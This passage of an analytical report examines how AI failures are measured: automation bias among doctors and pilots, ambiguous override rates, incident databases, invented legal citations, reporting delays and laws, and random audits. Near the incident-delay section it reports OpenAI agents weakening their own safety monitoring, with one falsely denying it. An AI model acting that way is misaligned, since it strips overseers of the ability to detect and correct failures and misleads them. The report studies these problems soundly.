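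When users rate sycophantic answers as good, someone else has to judge the answers. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with the verdicts of r/AmITheAsshole, and found that the models sided with the poster in an average of 51% of cases where the forum had blamed the poster. Outsiders aren't the ones being flattered, but they hear only one side of the story and apply their own norms. The test also included only posters whom the forum had blamed, so it can't show how often the models criticise people unfairly.

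Following up with users could reveal some of what outsiders can't see. A company could take a random sample of users who asked for personal advice, whatever rating they gave, and ask them two weeks later what they did and how it went. If the advice concerned a dispute, the company could also, with the user's consent, ask the friend or partner on the other side, who may be the first to know that the advice was bad.

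## Automation bias in professional review

Hospitals, law firms and software companies often rely on a qualified person to check an AI system's output. A doctor usually knows far more about a suggested diagnosis than a lay user would, and a doctor's correction is recorded without anyone having to complain. But reviewers can miss errors, and automation bias lowers their sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs they catch. If a hospital measures AI errors by counting corrections, the AI system looks more accurate when reviewers catch fewer errors.

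### Omission and commission errors

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a tumour that the software failed to mark, and a commission error by recording a harmless cyst as cancer because the software did.

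Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for six others.

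Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid therefore cut the detection rate for these events from 97% to 59%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others. An average score would have favoured the aid and hidden how badly people did when it failed. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so doubting an aid in general evidently doesn't tell people when to check it.

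In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and found that people become complacent, and so less watchful, when other tasks compete for their attention. A doctor who approves AI drafts between appointments is in a similar position.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which didn't exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These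 gaps include any help from the correct suggestions, so they overstate how far the wrong ones lowered accuracy below the radiologists' unaided level.

Later experiments used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%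 for the others.

Those averages include the three cases without a planted error. If doctors in both groups did equally well on these, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each case with an error. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the advice was probably larger.

Two studies from 2026 used a model's own mistakes instead of planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation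 was also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30% of cases. Among those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities, 63% to 80% of diagnoses matched the wrong one at the top.

One or two difficult cases could have had a large effect on the difference between formats, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each. Some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. Despite GPT-4's errors, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without it.

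Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded each doctor's answer before showing the AI's advice, which makes the effect of the advice easier to isolate. Forty-six doctors in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer.

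Doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have read a source generously because CORA's answer had already convinced them. Still, a citation that looks relevant may reassure experts as well as lay users.

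Reviewers can miss most of the errors in written drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors failed to correct two thirds of these faulty replies, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Each doctor reviewed all four faulty replies, so a hospital that counted corrections would have recorded about 27 errors out of 80.

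Human review sometimes works much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people edited notes produced by speech recognition. A misheard word may be easier to spot than plausible but unsuitable advice. Even in these notes, omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the editor has to notice that something is missing.

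*Mata v. Avianca* shows that a lawyer can file invented cases, but it can't show what share of invented cases lawyers catch, because a lawyer who finds one deletes it and no court hears about it. For software, the experiment by Wen and colleagues provides a rough comparison, since evaluators missed more of the faulty programs after the model was trained on human approval. But they judged small exercises, whereas a professional reviewing a change to a large codebase has more context and usually more code to read. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the idea of automation bias to AI reviewers rather than human ones, specifically models that look for security flaws with the help of other software.

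### When errors become rare

In the experiments with planted errors, between a fifth and a half of the AI suggestions or drafts were wrong. A good AI system fails much less often, which can make its errors harder to catch, because people find a smaller share of targets as the targets become less common (the *prevalence effect*).

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this effect from airport baggage screening and radiology. It also reanalyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms, which suggests they needed less evidence to call a cell cancerous.

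This caution is partly reasonable. Someone who knows that 90% of cells are healthy should hesitate before calling a doubtful one cancerous, if both mistakes are equally harmful. In cancer diagnosis, however, a missed case usually does much more harm than a second look.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each reviewer independently misses 51.1% of cancerous cells, a majority vote of three misses about 52%. Epping and colleagues found that at 10% prevalence, majority votes also missed more than individuals did. Acting whenever any one reviewer raises an alarm would catch more cases but also produce more false alarms.

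A more accurate AI system can be safer even if its reviewers become less alert. Suppose a system writes 10,000 reports, of which 1,000 are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. A new version gets only 200 wrong, but reviewers catch just 40% of those. The number of wrong reports that reviewers miss falls from 300 to 120. Corrections fall by 89%, from 700 to 80, so using them to measure the improvement would overstate both the 80% fall in errors and the 60% fall in missed errors.

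Rarity plausibly has this effect on people who review current AI systems, but the evidence is indirect. The students in the cell experiment had no AI advice, and Skitka's aid failed equally often for everyone who used it. None of the medical experiments compared reviewers who saw errors often with reviewers who saw them rarely.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the error rate, but the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written summaries of company accounts. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it looked up more figures as that rate rose. The result can't be applied directly to people, who get bored and have to infer the error rate from experience.

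### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The *override rate* is the share of an AI system's outputs that reviewers change or reject. It combines justified corrections with needless changes:

*override rate = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)*

A hospital can't work out the other three quantities from the override rate alone. For example, three hospitals could have the same 2% override rate for very different reasons.

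| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 250 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Sound drafts changed | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong drafts approved | 50 | 800 | 50 |

Hospital A has careful reviewers and a fairly good AI system. Hospital B's system makes errors four times as often, and its reviewers miss 80% of them. Hospital C has the best system, and three quarters of its reviewers' changes are unnecessary.

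High agreement with AI is just as hard to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from an AI system's list 84.2% of the time and its top suggestion 60.9% of the time. The clinicians could see the list, so they may have agreed because the AI was right or because they deferred to it.

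Recording reviewers' judgements before they see an AI system's recommendation shows how often they defer to it, and checking their final answers against a reference shows whether deferring was justified. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes an October 2026 study in which clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI system's recommendation. Their initial diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the system's recommendation in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, they were right 32% of the time. Frequent overrides would therefore have been a misleading sign of careful review in this study.

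### What helps reviewers

Reviewers seem to defer less if they decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a finding by Columbia University researchers that even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier evidence that asking people to decide first reduces overreliance. Deciding first isn't a complete remedy, since the doctors in the CORA study all answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. It also uses up some of the time the AI system was meant to save.

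Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A trained person can check a wrong instruction but gets no cue to check when the aid misses a problem. They also found that two-person crews were as prone to both errors as people working alone. The trial in Pakistan shows that doctors can remain vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

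Making people accountable has a less certain effect. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a flight simulation, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who personally felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, so an organisation can't rely on reviewers' own accounts of what they checked.

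More time might make mistakes less severe without making them less frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support (about 7%), wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25%. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the estimates appeared further from the truth under pressure. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI gave good advice.

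Thorough review may take more time than an employer has planned for. According to *For the record*, clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes.

Reviewers may not learn much from ordinary experience about where an AI system fails, even when they get feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had an AI system wrongly classify fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Doctors gave the treatment and saw outcomes showing that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn this. In real practice, outcomes often arrive months later or not at all.

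Carefully chosen feedback seems more promising. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues gave people feedback on some images while they labelled others. Of the images without feedback, 20% showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these cells when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when only 20% did. The same approach might keep reviewers alert to rare AI errors, although it requires inserting items with known answers into their work.

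### When experts reject correct advice

Experts can also trust an AI system too little. Ibrahim and colleagues' review of overreliance describes *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether, for example because they have seen it make mistakes. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 scored higher by itself. The doctors may have dismissed good advice or not known how to get it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that some later work has found larger benefits when doctors receive training in AI.

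Seniority doesn't guarantee better judgement about when to overrule an AI system. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents. When they rejected it, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases and senior residents in 14 of 30. The samples are small, and the professors may have disagreed with the AI over harder images.

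In the CORA study, doctors missed more correct answers by not taking good advice than they lost because of bad advice. Doctors who were wrong at first failed to adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 of 171 cases, while doctors who were right at first gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Both rates are about 36%, but CORA was right much more often than it was wrong when the two disagreed. A warning that made doctors 10 percentage points less likely to follow CORA in either situation would have saved about five correct answers and lost about 17. It would also have raised the override rate, which a hospital could easily have mistaken for better oversight.

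## Incident databases and legally required reports

An AI error that gets past a professional reviewer can still become known if it harms somebody and the harm attracts attention. Incident databases collect such cases. An accidental failure usually enters a database only if it goes unnoticed long enough to cause harm, or nearly cause it, and somebody then notices it, connects it to AI and publishes an account. The databases therefore omit both the errors that reviewers correct in time and the errors that nobody discovers.

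### How a case enters a database

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which encourages submissions even when people are unsure that an event qualifies. Human editors then decide whether to include it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the editors five questions: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without that system, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source adequately supports the account.

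A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stopped a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify. Editors also normally exclude wrong chatbot answers that nobody relied on and invented citations that a lawyer removes from a private draft. These rules make sense for a record of harm, but they leave out many of the failures a researcher would need to calculate an error rate.

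The OECD's AI incident monitor collects cases automatically, using only news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o, sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated events. They then classify the individual articles to check the first result. A third model, o3-mini, writes a summary and checks whether the event matches an existing entry. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

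Both databases therefore require a public account that ties the event to AI, as the West Midlands Police case eventually had.

### How counts can be too high

The same public event can enter a database more than once. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that later leads to a lawsuit, an inquiry and a fine could therefore produce several entries. Editors of the AI Incident Database are supposed to attach such developments to the original entry, although they may create separate entries for a large disinformation campaign and one notable episode within it.

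Automatic classification can also add false cases. The OECD's models examine about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep around 10, though the OECD's description also gives a figure of about 30. Suppose that 8 of the 1,000 are real incidents or hazards and the models find 5 of them. If the models also wrongly accept 0.5% of the other 992, they add about 5 false cases, and about half of the day's entries are wrong. Checking the articles should remove some errors, but the OECD's description gives no error rate.

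One entry may also represent many victims. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Chatbots present the same problem on a larger scale, because even a low rate of false answers can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. The number of entries therefore depends on how editors group cases as well as on the number of harmful events.

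### What studies of incidents can show

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. It left out the OECD's monitor because that monitor selects incidents automatically and uses a broader definition. Malicious use, often of deepfakes, contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%. Hallucination contributed to 56, or 11%.

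These figures show that malicious use is common among publicly reported incidents, but they can't show that it is more common than harmful hallucination. If one in 100 cases of malicious use and one in 10,000 harmful hallucinations were publicly reported, the true numbers would be 19,800 cases of malicious use and 560,000 harmful hallucinations. Such a difference in reporting is plausible because the victim of a fake pornographic video has a strong reason to complain and a story that newspapers will print, while a person who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

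Most of the harms in the study fell on people other than the AI system's user. Li and colleagues recorded overreliance as a harm in one of the 499 incidents. They recorded at most two harms per incident, so some overreliance may be recorded only as its consequences, such as a financial loss. But experiments readily find overreliance, so its near-absence here probably reflects which harms people report. Li and colleagues warn that sensational cases may be over-represented, and that people may hide unauthorised use of AI at work.

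Some of the recorded harm is also hypothetical. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible case. For example, after a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, the researchers coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. Their data can therefore undercount incidents while overstating the harm in some of the incidents recorded.

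*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts cases from the AI Incident Database by how the harm arose. Three of its six categories involve intent: systems designed to harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from systems that work as intended but are used in unsuitable settings. Hoffmann developed the categories from more than 200 incidents and tested them on a random sample of 200.

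Random selection makes that sample representative of the database, but not of AI failures in general. Hoffmann points out that the database depends on journalism and probably under-represents the less spectacular kinds of harm. The categories are still useful, because a single good example proves that a kind of harm exists.

Hoffmann needs stronger evidence for the claim that the risk of harm has correlated only weakly with a model's capability. The cases do show that simple, single-purpose systems can harm people. But measuring the correlation would require knowing how widely people use each kind of system and how much of its harm they notice. Errors by more capable models may be harder to notice.

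Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage. If stories about deepfakes double, the share for health can fall even if the number of health stories stays the same.

### Invented citations in court

Invented citations are among the easiest AI failures to confirm, because a cited case either exists or doesn't. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 American cases involving lawyers, in which opposing counsel or the court had discovered the invented citations.

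The best-known list of court cases involving AI hallucinations is *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material; an accusation by the other side isn't enough. If a lawyer spots a citation to an invented case and the opponent withdraws it, the court may never mention it, and then the list will not include the incident. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) similarly notes that the public sees only the people who got caught, and only if a court reported it.

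Lists also differ in what they include. In early June 2026, Charlotin's had 1,058 American cases, while the legal research service Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and its competitor Westlaw on 797. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by counting both suspected and confirmed ones.

Charlotin's list grew from about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By October it had apparently reached 2,203, the total that *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives for a public tracker. The growth has at least three possible causes, which can all operate at once.

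People are using AI for more legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The models may also have improved less at citation than at other tasks. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. In that test, GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

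Courts and lawyers are probably checking more, too. Free tools can now look up citations automatically, and Florida's supreme court has amended its rules to require people to verify the authorities they cite. If AI use rose by half and the share of invented citations that people caught rose by 30%, the number of recorded cases would almost double without any change in the models. Charlotin's list can't separate these causes. To do that, someone would have to check a random sample of filings from different years with the same method.

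Better tools won't catch everything. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI models could find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false. All the models had difficulty with subtle errors. A misdescribed ruling from a real case is harder to spot than an invented case, so invented cases are probably overrepresented in what courts report.

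The people on the list may not be typical either. About 60% of the American cases in June involved people representing themselves, and Stanford CIS found that roughly 90% of the lawyers in its sample worked alone or in small firms. These groups may rely on AI more heavily, but large firms also have staff who can catch invented citations before filing. Large firms sometimes miss them too, as in the emergency bankruptcy motion by Sullivan & Cromwell that Atherton and McGregor use as an example of an incident.

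### Why recent failures are undercounted

Databases take time to catch up with events. Of the 2,203 court matters listed in October 2026, 1,264 dated from that year and 939 from earlier years. But the December 2025 count was only 712. If both counts describe the same list, in December it was missing about 227 decisions that courts had already issued, almost a quarter of the 939.

Those late additions affect the apparent trend. About 90% of the 712 decisions, or roughly 640, dated from 2025, so the 1,264 from 2026 look like a near doubling. If almost all the late additions also dated from 2025, the 2025 total rises to about 870 and the increase shrinks to 45%. The 2026 figure was also incomplete, because the year wasn't over and some of its decisions will be added late.

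Failures that nobody is looking for can take longer to find. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that used language models to run about 40 scheduled jobs and send the results to its owner. In each incident, the system was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while its automated monitors showed nothing wrong. In about 70% of cases, a person noticed the problem by reading what the assistant had sent.

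In one incident, error messages leaked into an assistant's data, and a model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. In another, which lasted 60 days, the computer's security settings blocked a backup. They also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal.

The system also had 4,286 automated tests, almost none of which caught these failures. Wu included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, which excluded any bug that a test caught immediately, so the tests may still have been useful. The results also come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, so the 70% may not apply elsewhere.

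Wu calls the delays "right-censored" because failures still undetected at the end of the study are missing. Statisticians usually reserve *censoring* for known cases whose delay is still unfinished, such as a patient who is alive when a study ends. They use *truncation* when the researcher doesn't know that the case exists. Truncation is the harder problem here, since there is no list of unfinished cases. The assistant had been running only since early March, and the last incident in the study dates from 2 June, so a delay of much more than 90 days could not have appeared in the data.

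Truncation can make a constant failure rate look like an improvement. Suppose a company has 20 incidents every month, of which five become public in the month they happen and five more in each of the next three months. A chart drawn at the end of September would show 20 incidents for May, 20 for June, 15 for July, 10 for August and 5 for September. To compare the months fairly, an analyst could count only incidents that became public within a fixed time after they happened, such as 30 days.

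OpenAI's disclosures about its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, need the same caution. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved better after June, or OpenAI may not yet have found or published the later cases. Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. Weakened monitoring can leave other failures undetected, as well as the one that weakened it.

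The delay before the public learns of an incident includes both the time to detect it and the time to report it. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September. Those dates don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach. Better monitoring would shorten only that part, while a legal deadline for reporting would mainly shorten the time between noticing the breach and reporting it.

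Bajaj's finding that 53% of public incidents (19 of 36) were "silent" is a weak guide to how often such delays occur. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labelled 20 incidents, but only by type of failure. Five of the 19 were failures of evaluation systems, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without these, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. The dataset's sources also include the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software that dates from 1999 and is unrelated to language models.

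### What starts the reporting clock

Companies know much more about their failures than journalists do, but they have reasons not to write them down. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that fear of liability has held back the sharing of incident data, since a frank account of how a product harmed someone could help that person win a lawsuit. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says companies and governments have not contributed to a shared body of data as he had hoped.

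Laws can require some of this reporting. The three below cover different parties and define incidents differently, but under each, the deadline depends on someone becoming aware of the incident.

| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
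| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines are outer limits. A provider must normally report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, rather than wait until the fifteenth day. If it is still investigating when the deadline arrives, it must report anyway.

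The New York entry follows the governor's description of the law in December 2025. Under the bill the legislature passed that June, the reporting period also began when a developer learned facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The difference matters because a company could delay a formal determination more easily than it could deny what its staff already knew. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

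All three laws set a high threshold for reporting. Under Article 73, a serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 covers a narrower set of events, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk (one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

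Most of the failures discussed so far would therefore go unreported even if companies knew about them. The Medicare breach probably falls outside SB 53, and an invented citation certainly does. The bromide poisoning seriously harmed one man's health, but Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot is generally not one. However, a separate EU duty covers serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models.

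A reporting duty that begins only when a company learns of an incident can also discourage it from looking for incidents. Suppose two companies each have ten reportable incidents in a year. One audits its system, finds eight and reports them all. The other waits for complaints, finds two and reports both. Neither has missed a deadline, but the company that audited has filed four times as many reports and given potential claimants much more evidence.

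Companies also have reasons to look for faults. Finding one early may prevent a larger harm and a larger lawsuit, and a customer, an employee or a journalist might otherwise discover it first. California also accepts reports from the public and protects whistleblowers. The EU goes further in Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on the systems' performance for as long as people use them. A provider that avoided looking for faults would risk breaching that duty even if it never missed a reporting deadline.

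It is unclear whether deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident lead companies to search less. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and a fall in reports would be as ambiguous as a fall in complaints. But in hospitals, reviews of patient records find more harm than voluntary reports do, so there is little reason to expect a reporting duty to reveal most AI failures unless somebody also has to search for them. Regulators could make the reports easier to interpret by asking companies how many outputs they checked and how they chose them. They could then distinguish a company that found no incidents in 50,000 randomly chosen outputs from one that checked none.

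## Random audits and corrected automated grading

The most direct way to find unreported failures is to draw outputs at random and have experts check each one. An answer that delighted its user is then as likely to be checked as one that drew a complaint. Looking up the citations in a random sample of ChatGPT's legal answers in early 2023 could have exposed invented cases like *Varghese* while the people relying on them still thought they were real.

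Hospitals have audited random samples of patient records for decades, and these audits find far more harm than voluntary reporting does. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) reviewed 795 randomly chosen patient records from three American hospitals. Trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or an order for an antidote, and investigated whether medical care had injured the patient. Doctors then checked the findings.

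The record review found 354 of the 393 adverse events found by any method. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems found 4. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes. At one of them, judged against a more detailed review, the trigger method identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, and voluntary reports identified none.

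Classen and colleagues counted any injury from care, preventable or not, so a known side effect of a correctly prescribed drug could count as an adverse event. Many nurses would see no reason to report that kind of event, so these figures don't show that staff concealed 99% of their mistakes.

The US health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found a similar gap among patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that incident reports captured 14% of harmful events. According to HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported*, staff didn't consider 61% of all events reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind they usually reported but hadn't on that occasion. Even among the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability, staff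 had reported only 2.

The much higher capture rate in HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, isn't comparable to the earlier figure because the follow-up also gave hospitals credit for events in their other surveillance systems. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that 49% of the 266 events were missing and another 16% were unclear, which puts the share captured between 35% and 51%. Staff had not regarded 46% of the missed events as harm, so reminders to report would do little about those.

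### How many outputs to check

A small random sample is enough to measure common failures. If experts find errors in 20 of 400 answers, the estimated failure rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%.

Measuring rare failures takes much larger samples. If a fraction *p* of outputs are failures, the chance that *n* random outputs contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). An auditor who finds no failures in 1,000 random outputs can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no failures.

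*Stratified sampling* makes better use of experts' time by having them check a larger share of the outputs that are likely to fail. For example, a simple filter might mark 20,000 of a million answers as risky because they mention drug doses, and experts might then check 1,000 of the risky answers and 1,000 of the rest.

| | Risky answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20,000 | 980,000 |
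| Answers checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures found | 100 | 2 |
| Estimated failures in the group | 2,000 | 1,960 |

The estimated total is 3,960 failures, or about 0.4% of all answers. An analyst who forgot to weight the groups would divide 102 failures by 2,000 checks and report 5.1%. The experts have 102 failures to study, whereas a simple random sample of 2,000 would have contained about 8.

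The estimate of the total is hardly more precise than one from a simple random sample, though. Almost all of its uncertainty comes from the two failures found among the other answers, each of which counts as 980 failures in the estimate. Checking about 1,760 of the other answers and 240 of the risky ones would have cut the margin of error by about a fifth. A filter helps most when it misses very few failures, and the only way to find out how many it misses is to keep checking answers it didn't mark.

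### A coffee-ordering agent and its judge

Many companies use judge models instead of experts, who are slow and expensive. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested this approach by having people read the same conversations that had been graded automatically. The conversations were between an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand and a test program simulating customers.

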